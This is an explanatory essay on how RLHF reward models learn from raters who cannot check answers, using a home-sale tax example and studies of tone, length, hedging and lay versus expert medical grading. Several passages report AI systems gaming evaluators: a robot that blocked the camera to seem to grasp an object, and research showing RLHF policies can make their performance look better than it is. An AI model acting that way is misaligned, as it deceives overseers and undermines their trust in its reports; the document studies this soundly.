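# Reward models trained on rankings by raters who cannot check the answers: persuasiveness and accuracy

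## Ranking answers one cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. People rank answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method relies on people being able to tell a better answer from a worse one. Almost anyone can give a useful opinion on a short poem or a thank-you letter, but many people cannot tell which answer to a question of law, medicine or tax is right, and they rank the answers anyway. Their rankings may then reflect how convincing each answer sounds.

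### From ranking to reward to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI started from a language model that had already learned to follow instructions by imitating answers people wrote. RLHF itself then took three steps.

1. **Ranking.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, to act as raters: people who rank or score model answers. A rater saw a prompt with between four and nine answers and put the answers in order. An ordering of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and an ordering of nine contains 36. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.
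2. **Reward model.** A separate model trained on those comparisons. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one (the formula can wait). From then on the reward model stands in for the raters.
3. **Policy.** The policy is the language model in training. It wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm shifted the policy towards whatever scored well. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. Nobody ranked anything for these prompts.

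The raters' choice is the only evidence in this procedure about which of two answers is better. Nobody checks the answers against a statute book or a medical reference unless the raters do.

Rankings can be used to teach goals that a person can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate and may struggle to write as a formula, such as a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had this aim in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. About 900 such choices, made by one person in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot the backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing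 a formula for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) makes the same argument for text, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

That holds for backflips, where anyone can see whether the robot lands on its feet, but the researchers knew it would not hold everywhere. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, they warned that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

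A ranking is also a relative judgement. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives rather than correct, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. A rater who sees two wrong answers still has to prefer one or call a tie, and the record of that choice doesn't show that both were wrong.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone at this stage of training. When a program can check the result, as with many mathematical problems, they can reward correct answers directly, which Lambert treats as a separate, newer method. Developers also use language models to do some of the ranking, though the proportion for the latest systems is not public. Usually no program can check a free-text answer to a homeowner's tax question, so a person or a language model has to judge it.

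### Accuracy and persuasiveness

An answer is accurate if its claims and conclusion are right by the best available standard, which may be a statute, a computed result, or the judgment of a panel of experts with enough time. Its persuasiveness is how strongly it leads a rater to accept or prefer it, whether or not it is right. Persuasiveness, unlike accuracy, depends on the reader, so an answer that persuades a schoolteacher may not persuade an accountant.

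Persuasiveness and accuracy usually go together. Raters know a good deal about the world, and anyone can spot many errors, such as an answer that contradicts itself or ignores half of the question. InstructGPT became more truthful as its raters came to like it more. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the text in the prompt, such as summaries, it made up content in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. But on these tasks raters can check the answer against the source on the screen. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that tend to draw false answers from people and models, with no source text to check against. They found small but significant gains, except in their smallest model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. So training on preferences can improve accuracy, and it did so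 here even though the team put helpfulness to the user first during training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

A pair of answers is an agreement pair if the more accurate answer is also the more persuasive one, and a conflict pair if it is the less persuasive one. A rater who judges only by persuasiveness ranks every agreement pair correctly, so only conflict pairs show what a rater is judging by. If a dataset has few conflict pairs, its rankings can be mostly correct even though its raters check nothing. Agreement among raters does not show that they are accurate either. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but two raters persuaded by the same wrong answer also count as agreeing.

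The difference between human approval and quality matters more once a policy trains on such rankings. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe that the reward model learns human approval rather than a true measure of quality, so a policy can increase its reward by winning approval without improving its answers.

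### A home sale after 18 months

For example, an unmarried homeowner in the United States buys a house, lives in it for 18 months, and sells it to take a new job in a distant city. The gain on the sale is 120,000 dollars. The owner asks a language model how much of the gain is taxable, and a rater sees two answers.

The confident answer is that the whole 120,000 dollars is taxable, because a single seller can exclude up to 250,000 dollars of gain only after owning the home and living in it for two of the previous five years, and eighteen months is too short.

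In the hedged answer, the seller also fails the two-year test, but people who move for work may qualify for a reduced exclusion. If the new workplace is far enough away and no other recent home sale disqualifies the seller, the limit is probably $187,500 and none of the gain is taxable. The answer includes advice to confirm the details.

The hedged answer is right. The rule is in the IRS's *Publication 523*, the US tax authority's guide to selling a home. An owner who fails the two-year test can still claim a partial exclusion if the main reason for the sale was a change of workplace, a health problem or an unforeseeable event. A new job qualifies if it is at least 50 miles farther from the home than the old one was, and if the change came while the owner owned and lived in the home. A worksheet gives the amount. The owner takes the shortest of three periods (time of residence, time of ownership,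 and time since any earlier sale on which the owner used the exclusion), divides the months by 24, and multiplies by 250,000 dollars:

18 ÷ 24 × 250,000 = 187,500 dollars

Only gain above that limit is taxable, and the gain of 120,000 dollars is well below it. The fraction reduces the limit, but someone could easily apply it to the gain instead, excluding 90,000 dollars and reporting 30,000 as taxable. That answer would be wrong, but it would look better informed than the confident one.

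A conscientious rater who runs a quick search may well find the IRS's *Sale of residence*, a short page of tax tips that states, "To claim the exclusion, you must meet the ownership and use tests." It sets both tests at two years and doesn't mention job moves. It refers readers to Publication 523 only for worksheets and for homes that were also rented out or used for business. The IRS's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home* says that the two-year rule applies "in general" and that exceptions exist, but leaves the details of those exceptions to Publication 523. A rater in a hurry could read either page and believe that the IRS had confirmed the wrong answer.

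The search confirms the confident answer's premise. The two-year test exists, the seller fails it, and every sentence of the answer except the last would pass a fact-check or come close. The mistake is concluding that the seller therefore owes tax on everything, because failing the test rules out the full exclusion but not the partial one. To catch this, the rater has to look for a rule that is missing from the confident answer.

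The hedges in the other answer are necessary because the result depends on the distance and on earlier sales. Experiments are needed to find out whether raters see such conditions as signs of care or of ignorance.

### Expertise, time and access

A rater may be unable to check the home-sale answers for three different reasons.

One reason raters cannot check an answer is lack of expertise. A rater who has never heard of a partial exclusion does not know to look for one. More time may not help much. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, which better practice can ease but not remove.

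Lack of time is a more ordinary obstacle to checking. Publication 523 is freely available, and a patient lay reader could work through it from the eligibility test to the worksheet. But it is long, and a rater paid per answer has a reason to stop at the tax-tips page. Casper and colleagues regard mistakes from haste and inattention as tractable, meaning that developers could reduce them without giving up RLHF.

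Checking an answer also requires access to the facts and sources. The rater has only the question as the owner typed it, so even a tax lawyer with enough time could not tell whether "distant" means 45 miles, or whether the owner sold a previous home ten months before this sale and used the exclusion then. If the owner had used it, the worksheet would give 10/24 of 250,000, or about 104,167 dollars, and roughly 15,833 dollars of the gain would be taxable.

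An early example of the access problem comes from a task OpenAI described, in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. More careful rating would not have fixed the problem, because the raters lacked the information they needed.

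*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer what seems better given that belief. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, takes extra steps to impress the rater, or both. The theorems concern an idealised rater, so they do not establish how often these conditions hold for real raters, but they show that the problem can arise even when raters are neither careless nor foolish.

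The three reasons call for different remedies. Hiring an accountant adds expertise and paying by the hour gives raters more time, but in either case the rater still doesn't know how far away the new job is. All three can also lead raters to make the same error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That is reasonable for occasional lapses, such as missing part of a two-second clip, but it doesn't account for errors raters share because they all consulted the same tax-tips page.

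### Credence goods

People were buying advice they could not judge long before language models existed. Economists call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. The term goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts such goods with petrol, clothes and wine. Buyers know what petrol is, can inspect clothes before paying, and can judge a wine by drinking it.

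Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, describes a driver whose engine needs only an adjustment but who gets a new engine instead. The car runs, and the driver cannot tell the difference. The survey also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The gap may reflect physicians' ability to judge the advice, but their families may also differ from other patients in health and in willingness to have surgery.

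The confident tax answer is a credence good of this sort. An owner who follows it declares the gain, pays the tax, and may never learn that it was not due. The rater is even less likely to find out, because the rater does not file the return and would not hear about any problems with it.

The mechanic in the economists' models knows what the car needs and profits from pretending otherwise, but RLHF can produce misleading answers without any such motive. If raters prefer confident answers often enough, training makes those answers more common, whether or not anything in the model distinguishes them from correct ones. The traditional safeguards are therefore only partly useful. Liability and the separation of doctors from pharmacies change the seller's incentives, but asking the mechanic for the replaced part gives the customer something to inspect, and raters could use an equivalent.

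Whether RLHF has this problem in practice is an empirical matter that comes down to three questions. When accuracy and persuasiveness conflict, which does the reward track? How much do lay graders, who have no professional training in the field, differ from expert graders on the same answers? How can a developer detect the gap when the usual measure is the raters' own rankings?

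## What raters go by when they cannot check an answer

A rater who cannot check two answers still has to rank them, with little to go on except how they read. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, or formed preferences on the spot from whatever the context suggested. The paper is mainly about value judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful, but a lay rater judging an answer about tax law is in much the same position.

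Raters who cannot check an answer might judge it by its confident tone, length, tidy layout, technical words or references to sources. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length and confidence among the common sources of error in preference data. The evidence about human readers is fairly good for length and confidence but thin for the rest.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first examined what a single overall score captures. Crowd workers marked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly by language models) for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Because the crowd workers could mark only the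 errors they noticed, this experiment could not show how many they missed.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by placing a hidden instruction, or preamble, before each request. One preamble told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another asked for a cautious, defensive and uncertain response, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third asked for short, simple words, and a fourth for long words and technical terms. Five models produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers marked errors, a second scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the preambles had worked.

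Telling a model to sound sure might also change how often it is wrong, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Preamble | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simpler wording | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| More complex wording | 4.4% | 18.6% |

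Under every preamble, crowd workers marked fewer answers as wrong than the researchers did, but the gap depended heavily on tone. Crowd workers marked more errors in the unassertive answers than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers found errors in almost a quarter of the assertive answers, and the crowd workers found them in about one in fifty.

The cautious preamble changed how the models sounded, but it also made them refuse more requests, 24% against 3.5% without a preamble. Because a refusal contains few facts to get wrong, Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, and they report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. Leaving them out still does not make the conditions equal. The models may have refused the requests they would have got wrong, and the unassertive answers that remained tended to be shorter,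 so they made fewer claims that could be false.

The researchers' own counts are small, too. If they spread their 300 answers evenly, they checked 60 per preamble, so 20.3% is about twelve wrong answers and 12.5% is seven or eight. That drop could be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% in the assertive answers is far too large for chance to explain. The researchers concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, since they were testing their own hypothesis, but bias alone seems unlikely to produce a gap of that size.

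A check in the first experiment suggests why tone affects counts of factual errors, which are supposed to be separate from how pleasant an answer is to read. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with the wrong request, which made it off topic but no less true. Crowd workers marked more factual errors in these answers anyway. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer and let it influence each specific judgement.

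Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68 (0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one). This result is harder to interpret, because good answers may tend to sound more assertive.

### Hedges in preference data

In real preference data, raters' dislike of hedging is clearer than their liking for emphasis. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. They also slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text. On this evidence, raters are most likely to prefer a plain statement, like the confident answer in the home-sale example.

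These differences are small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so part of the pattern may not come from people. The comparison also doesn't control for accuracy. If models hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong, raters who rejected hedged texts may have been rejecting worse answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to the wording of a model's reply when its content is removed. They showed 25 people in the United States questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...". The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on both emphatic openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. They therefore trusted replies that didn't mention confidence about as much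 as replies that claimed certainty.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test with bilingual speakers, 45 for each language paired with English. On average, participants relied on about 65% of emphatic openings, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Hedges are more common in Japanese, and participants discounted them more readily there than in English. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that even within one language, people differ substantially in how much uncertainty they read into the same hedge, so a dataset with many raters mixes several readings of words like "probably".

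The participants in these two experiments were deciding whether to trust an answer, which differs somewhat from ranking answers for pay, because someone may prefer a hedged answer and still look it up. But the results are consistent with the error counts from the crowd workers, who were doing a rater's job.

### Length

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how length and accuracy affect raters' choices. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. Some answers were correct and some had deliberate errors, and each was about 50 or 100 words long. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a gap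 in points corresponds to an expected share of wins.

Among the crowd workers, long answers with several major errors scored 1025 and short correct answers scored 970. With that 55-point gap, the long answers would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The graduates favored the short correct answers, 1029 to 892.

The ratings also allow a rough comparison of how much each flaw mattered. Among the crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while planting major errors in a full-length one lowered it by 66. Among the graduates, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and the errors lowered it by 270. Both groups liked longer answers about equally, but the graduates penalized errors much more.

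Some of those errors were obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters could doubt that advice without training, so the experiment may have measured their attention as much as their ability. The graduates were also not specialists in the topics, and 200 comparisons are too few to rate twelve versions precisely.

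Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, put people in a position close to that of a rater who cannot check an answer. They showed people questions that most could not answer without expertise, along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They varied the explanation across three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

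Raters do not always prefer longer answers, however. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) found that crowd raters preferred short, direct answers even when these might be incomplete. The paper examined 50 explanations from experts and 50 from crowd raters who had compared answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that supported its answers with web pages. The crowd raters cited conciseness and specific detail far more often than the experts did, while the experts mentioned completeness about twice as often.

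The two sets of results may be compatible, since a 100-word answer can have more substance than a 50-word one, while an answer of several paragraphs can tire a reader. Raters' stated reasons are also weaker evidence than their choices, because length may sway them without their knowing it. The crowd raters' comments about specific detail are probably more useful here, because a precise figure makes an answer look informed whether or not the figure is right. The mistaken home-sale calculation has this advantage, since it gives precise figures of 90,000 dollars excluded and 30,000 taxable.

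### Vocabulary, citations and layout

Technical vocabulary did not mislead crowd workers the way tone did. They marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones, not a significant difference. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers, so if anything the crowd workers underrated the accuracy of the complex ones. Complexity did correlate with overall quality scores, at 0.53. But people who rated an answer as complex also tended to rate it as assertive, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two, so the correlation is weak evidence that jargon alone wins over lay raters.

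The closest evidence on citations comes from how the WebGPT raters used real ones. Xu and colleagues report that these raters, who lacked expertise in the subject, generally judged whether a statement was factual by looking for support in the documents supplied. This procedure is sensible, but it covers only part of the answer and can test only what the answer contains, which is why raters could search and still accept the confident home-sale answer. The analysis doesn't show whether a citation persuades raters who don't open it, or whether an irrelevant citation is as persuasive as a good one.

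Layout is the least studied of these cues. None of the experiments above varied headings, bullet points or numbered steps on their own. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a different kind of presentation. It compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Tone and length affect people, but other changes in presentation may not.

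### Time and pay

Hosking and colleagues told the crowd workers who marked errors to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. These workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay was more than 13 pounds an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, and judge each answer on seven kinds of error. Workers who gave only an overall score earned 30 pence per pair, which implies less than a minute and a half.

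At the same rate per pair, a rater who spent ten minutes on each one, which is still not long for a tax question, would have earned 3.60 pounds an hour.

Other studies gave people similar amounts of time. Wu and Aji made their crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, so that they would read the answers, and the graduates in their study took about two minutes per comparison. The annotators in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) also averaged two minutes per pair. They were mostly graduate students in computer science, judging answers about history, politics and biology. They could consult Wikipedia, but said that experts in the subject could better judge whether the answers were correct.

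Few of these raters seem to have been careless. When Hosking and colleagues included an answer to a different request in a pair, crowd workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Such an attention check confirms that a rater has noticed what the answer is about, which takes seconds, but a rater can pass it without looking anything up.

More time alone may not make raters more accurate. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people judge factual claims with various kinds of help and found almost no correlation (0.099) between time taken and accuracy. Among people who had only a model's explanation to go on, the correlation was −0.539, so longer judgements tended to be less accurate. But people take longer on hard claims and get more of them wrong, so these correlations don't prove that extra time is useless. Testing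 that would require randomly assigning different amounts of time. Still, rereading a persuasive explanation is much less useful than comparing it with another source.

Companies do not necessarily recruit raters with the expertise to check answers. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another, and Anthropic selected people who wrote well, hypothesizing that they would also judge well. Neither criterion tests whether a rater can, for example, find an exception in a tax guide.

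### When the cues are worth following

People who know a subject tend to speak about it with more confidence and precision, so raters have some reason to judge an answer by its tone and detail. Language models show some of the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions, using prompts designed to draw out expressions of confidence. The models were right in 53% of their emphatic answers and 32% of their hedged ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

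Suppose a rater compares one emphatic and one hedged answer, and that the two are right or wrong independently at those rates. (Two answers to the same question would not really be independent, so this is only an illustration.) The chance that only the emphatic answer is right, and the chance that only the hedged one is, are:

0.53 × 0.68 ≈ 0.36

0.47 × 0.32 ≈ 0.15

When exactly one of the two answers is right, it is the emphatic one about 71% of the time. A rater who always picks the emphatic answer therefore gets about 71% of these pairs right without checking anything, compared with 50% for random guessing. The same rater gets all of the remaining 29%, the conflict pairs, wrong. Adding more raters with the same habit would not help, because they would make the same errors.

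How well emphatic wording indicates accuracy depends on the model. Rathi and colleagues found that a 2024 version of GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used emphatic wording, though about 15% of its emphatic answers were still wrong. For two Llama models, the wording made no significant difference to accuracy, so it would not have helped a rater pick out correct answers. Newer models may differ.

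Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared how assertive GPT-4's explanations sounded with what they call the model's internal certainty. They asked GPT-4 to judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score, which they then adjusted against known answers. Internal certainty here is therefore a corrected self-report, not a direct measurement of the model's workings. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored the assertiveness of each explanation. Across the dataset, certainty and assertiveness correlated at 0.3.

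The same work reports a much lower correlation between assertiveness and certainty, 0.064 (0.054 in its table of results), for explanations prepared for a survey of 467 Americans. When the respondents rated the assertiveness themselves, the correlation was 0.145. But GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation for the survey into a more assertive and a less assertive version, which changed the tone without changing the certainty. That would push the correlation towards zero even for a model whose own wording was quite informative about its certainty. The correlation of 0.3 is the fairer measure of how GPT-4 expresses itself, though it is still weak.

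When a model states its confidence as a number, the signal can be stronger, but people do not necessarily use it well. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five models on reasoning problems and found that accuracy rose with stated confidence, although all five models' stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy. In another experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points, and their accuracy was not significantly higher than when they saw the answer alone.

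People can do much better than this if the cue is reliable and they get feedback on it. Zhou and colleagues turned their trivia task into a 50-round game with feedback after each round. When emphatic wording always accompanied a right answer and hedged wording a wrong one, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence.

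Whether raters should rely on these cues therefore depends on what produces them. If a model sounds sure because it is more likely to be right, its tone is a useful guide to accuracy. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, however, the models sounded sure because their preambles instructed them to, and crowd workers trusted them more although they were no more accurate. Training a policy to please raters could likewise make it sound surer without making it more accurate.

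A rater would have trouble noticing the change. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues put five emphatic wrong answers into the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though the wording was reliable again and they were still getting feedback. Someone who ranks answers about capital gains usually gets no feedback.

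## Lay and expert judgements of medical answers

The crowd workers who trusted assertive answers disagreed with a few researchers who had checked the facts. In medicine, several studies have compared the judgements of lay graders and people with professional training on the same answers. In some of these studies, the experts judged whether an answer was accurate. In others, they chose only which answer was better, so the results compare the two groups' preferences but do not show which group is right.

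### Doubtful answers that lay graders accepted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians judge the accuracy of medical answers separately from lay people's opinions of them. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians then rated whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose no and at most two chose maybe. By this standard, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy.

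The lay graders saw a selection of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer per question, without knowing who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales.

| Answers | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfying | Would follow the advice |
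|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on any of these measures, and willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly across the three groups.

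Lay graders did give the high-accuracy answers better marks than the low-accuracy ones, so they were not entirely insensitive to accuracy. But 95% against 87% is a small difference to build a ranking on. If a grader accepts one answer of each kind at those rates, independently, the two get the same verdict about 83% of the time:

0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.13 ≈ 0.83

A rater who has to rank such a pair must rely on something other than validity. But nobody in the experiment ranked two answers side by side, and a direct comparison might have revealed differences that yes-or-no judgements did not show.

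GPT-3's answers averaged 40 to 44 words and the doctors' 47, not a significant difference, so length does not explain why GPT-3 did so well. Participants found GPT-3 easier to understand, rating its answers about 4.5 for clarity against 4.0 for the doctors'. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. If the doctor is right, GPT-3's hedge made a wrong answer harder to fault, unlike in the home-sale example, where the hedged answer was correct.

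The 87% is not quite the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right (the false positive rate). An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians marked it "maybe" and one marked it "yes", and such an answer may be vague or incomplete without being wrong. GPT-3 is also an old model. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings extend to newer models but did not test this.

The physicians' marks may also be biased, because they knew a model had written the answers. Three of the four later graded the doctors' answers too, and they rated GPT-3's significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians from the same institutions graded both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of these measures. Some of this contrast may come from differences between the two groups of physicians. But if knowing the source made the original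 four harsher, some answers in the low-accuracy group were more accurate than their label indicated, and the lay graders who accepted them were less mistaken than the study's title implies.

### What an agreement figure means

Lay graders can be called wrong only if different experts would give much the same verdict. Researchers test this by having several experts grade the same answers and measuring how often they agree, though the raw percentage can be misleading.

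Take two physicians who each read the same 100 answers and each call 90 of them correct. They both say "correct" for 82 answers and both say "wrong" for 2, and they split on the other 16. They agree on 84%, which looks good. But if each had handed out 90 "corrects" at random, they would have agreed on about 82% anyway:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

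(0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value here is a fair measure of agreement, because the physicians agreed on only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them called wrong.

Other versions of kappa define chance differently. Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing grader would use every category equally often, so with two categories chance agreement is always 50%. For the same two physicians it gives

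(0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.68

The same 100 pairs of verdicts therefore yield 0.11 or 0.68, depending on the formula. Randolph's version avoids very low values when nearly all the answers are good, but it can be high even when experts do not agree on which answers are bad. Comparing kappas from different studies can be misleading if the studies used different versions.

### How far clinicians agree

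In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians grade answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had three answers, one each from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and three of the six physicians graded each answer. They judged whether it was correct (in line with current medical knowledge), whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks such as reasons to avoid a drug. They graded either the whole answer or a sample of its sentences, one at a time. The table gives their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa. The two figures in the last column come from two ways of scoring the sentence judgements.

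| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

For whole answers, the researchers reduced the ratings to three categories, so chance agreement is one third, and a kappa of 0.74 means that two physicians agreed on correctness about 83% of the time. Most of the answers got high marks, so, as in the example above, this figure doesn't show how well the physicians agreed on which answers were wrong.

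Agreement about risks was poor under either method. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this judgement is inherently hard because graders have to think about what an answer should have said. The home-sale rater had the same difficulty with the missing exception. A physician is much more likely than a lay person to know that a risk exists, but physicians still disagree about whether an answer has dealt with it.

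The physicians also seem to have judged answers by something besides accuracy. When they graded whole answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, those written by other physicians scored 0.78, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When the answers were graded sentence by sentence, the physician-written ones scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistook length for content. If so, doctors share the crowd workers' preference for longer answers, even when asked to judge correctness.

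A less damaging explanation is that a short answer can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true, and only someone judging the whole answer would mark it down for that. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, so the sentence scores are not necessarily better.

These graders had more time than the crowd workers in the previous section. They spent about four minutes on an answer when judging it as a whole and nearly eight when judging it sentence by sentence. They were a mixed group of freelancers, including specialists in pathology and radiology, grading answers to primary care questions, so family doctors might agree with each other more. Bologna and colleagues found that only four of 14 earlier studies with expert graders reported how well the experts agreed.

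Agreement can be much higher if graders have the right answer in front of them. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and asked six medical experts whether models' answers were correct, showing them the official answer. On 15 control questions that all of them graded, agreement was 0.921 by Fleiss's kappa, which can be used for more than two graders. The researchers had first dropped one grader who disagreed with the rest, which raises the figure. Exam questions also have a single intended answer, unlike many patients' questions. The result is therefore better evidence of how reliably experts can match an answer to a key than of how far they would agree on medical advice.

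The same study compared the experts with an LLM judge, a language model that graded the same answers. Across 743 judgements, Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.649. The experts accepted 220 answers and the judge accepted 270. These totals and the kappa imply that the judge accepted about 83 of the 523 answers the experts rejected, a false positive rate of 16%. Lasik and colleagues found that LLM judges relied more on overlap with the official answer's wording and often missed errors of context, while the experts attended to clinical and linguistic mistakes. The judge also had the official answer, so access to it was not enough to make the judge grade as the experts did.

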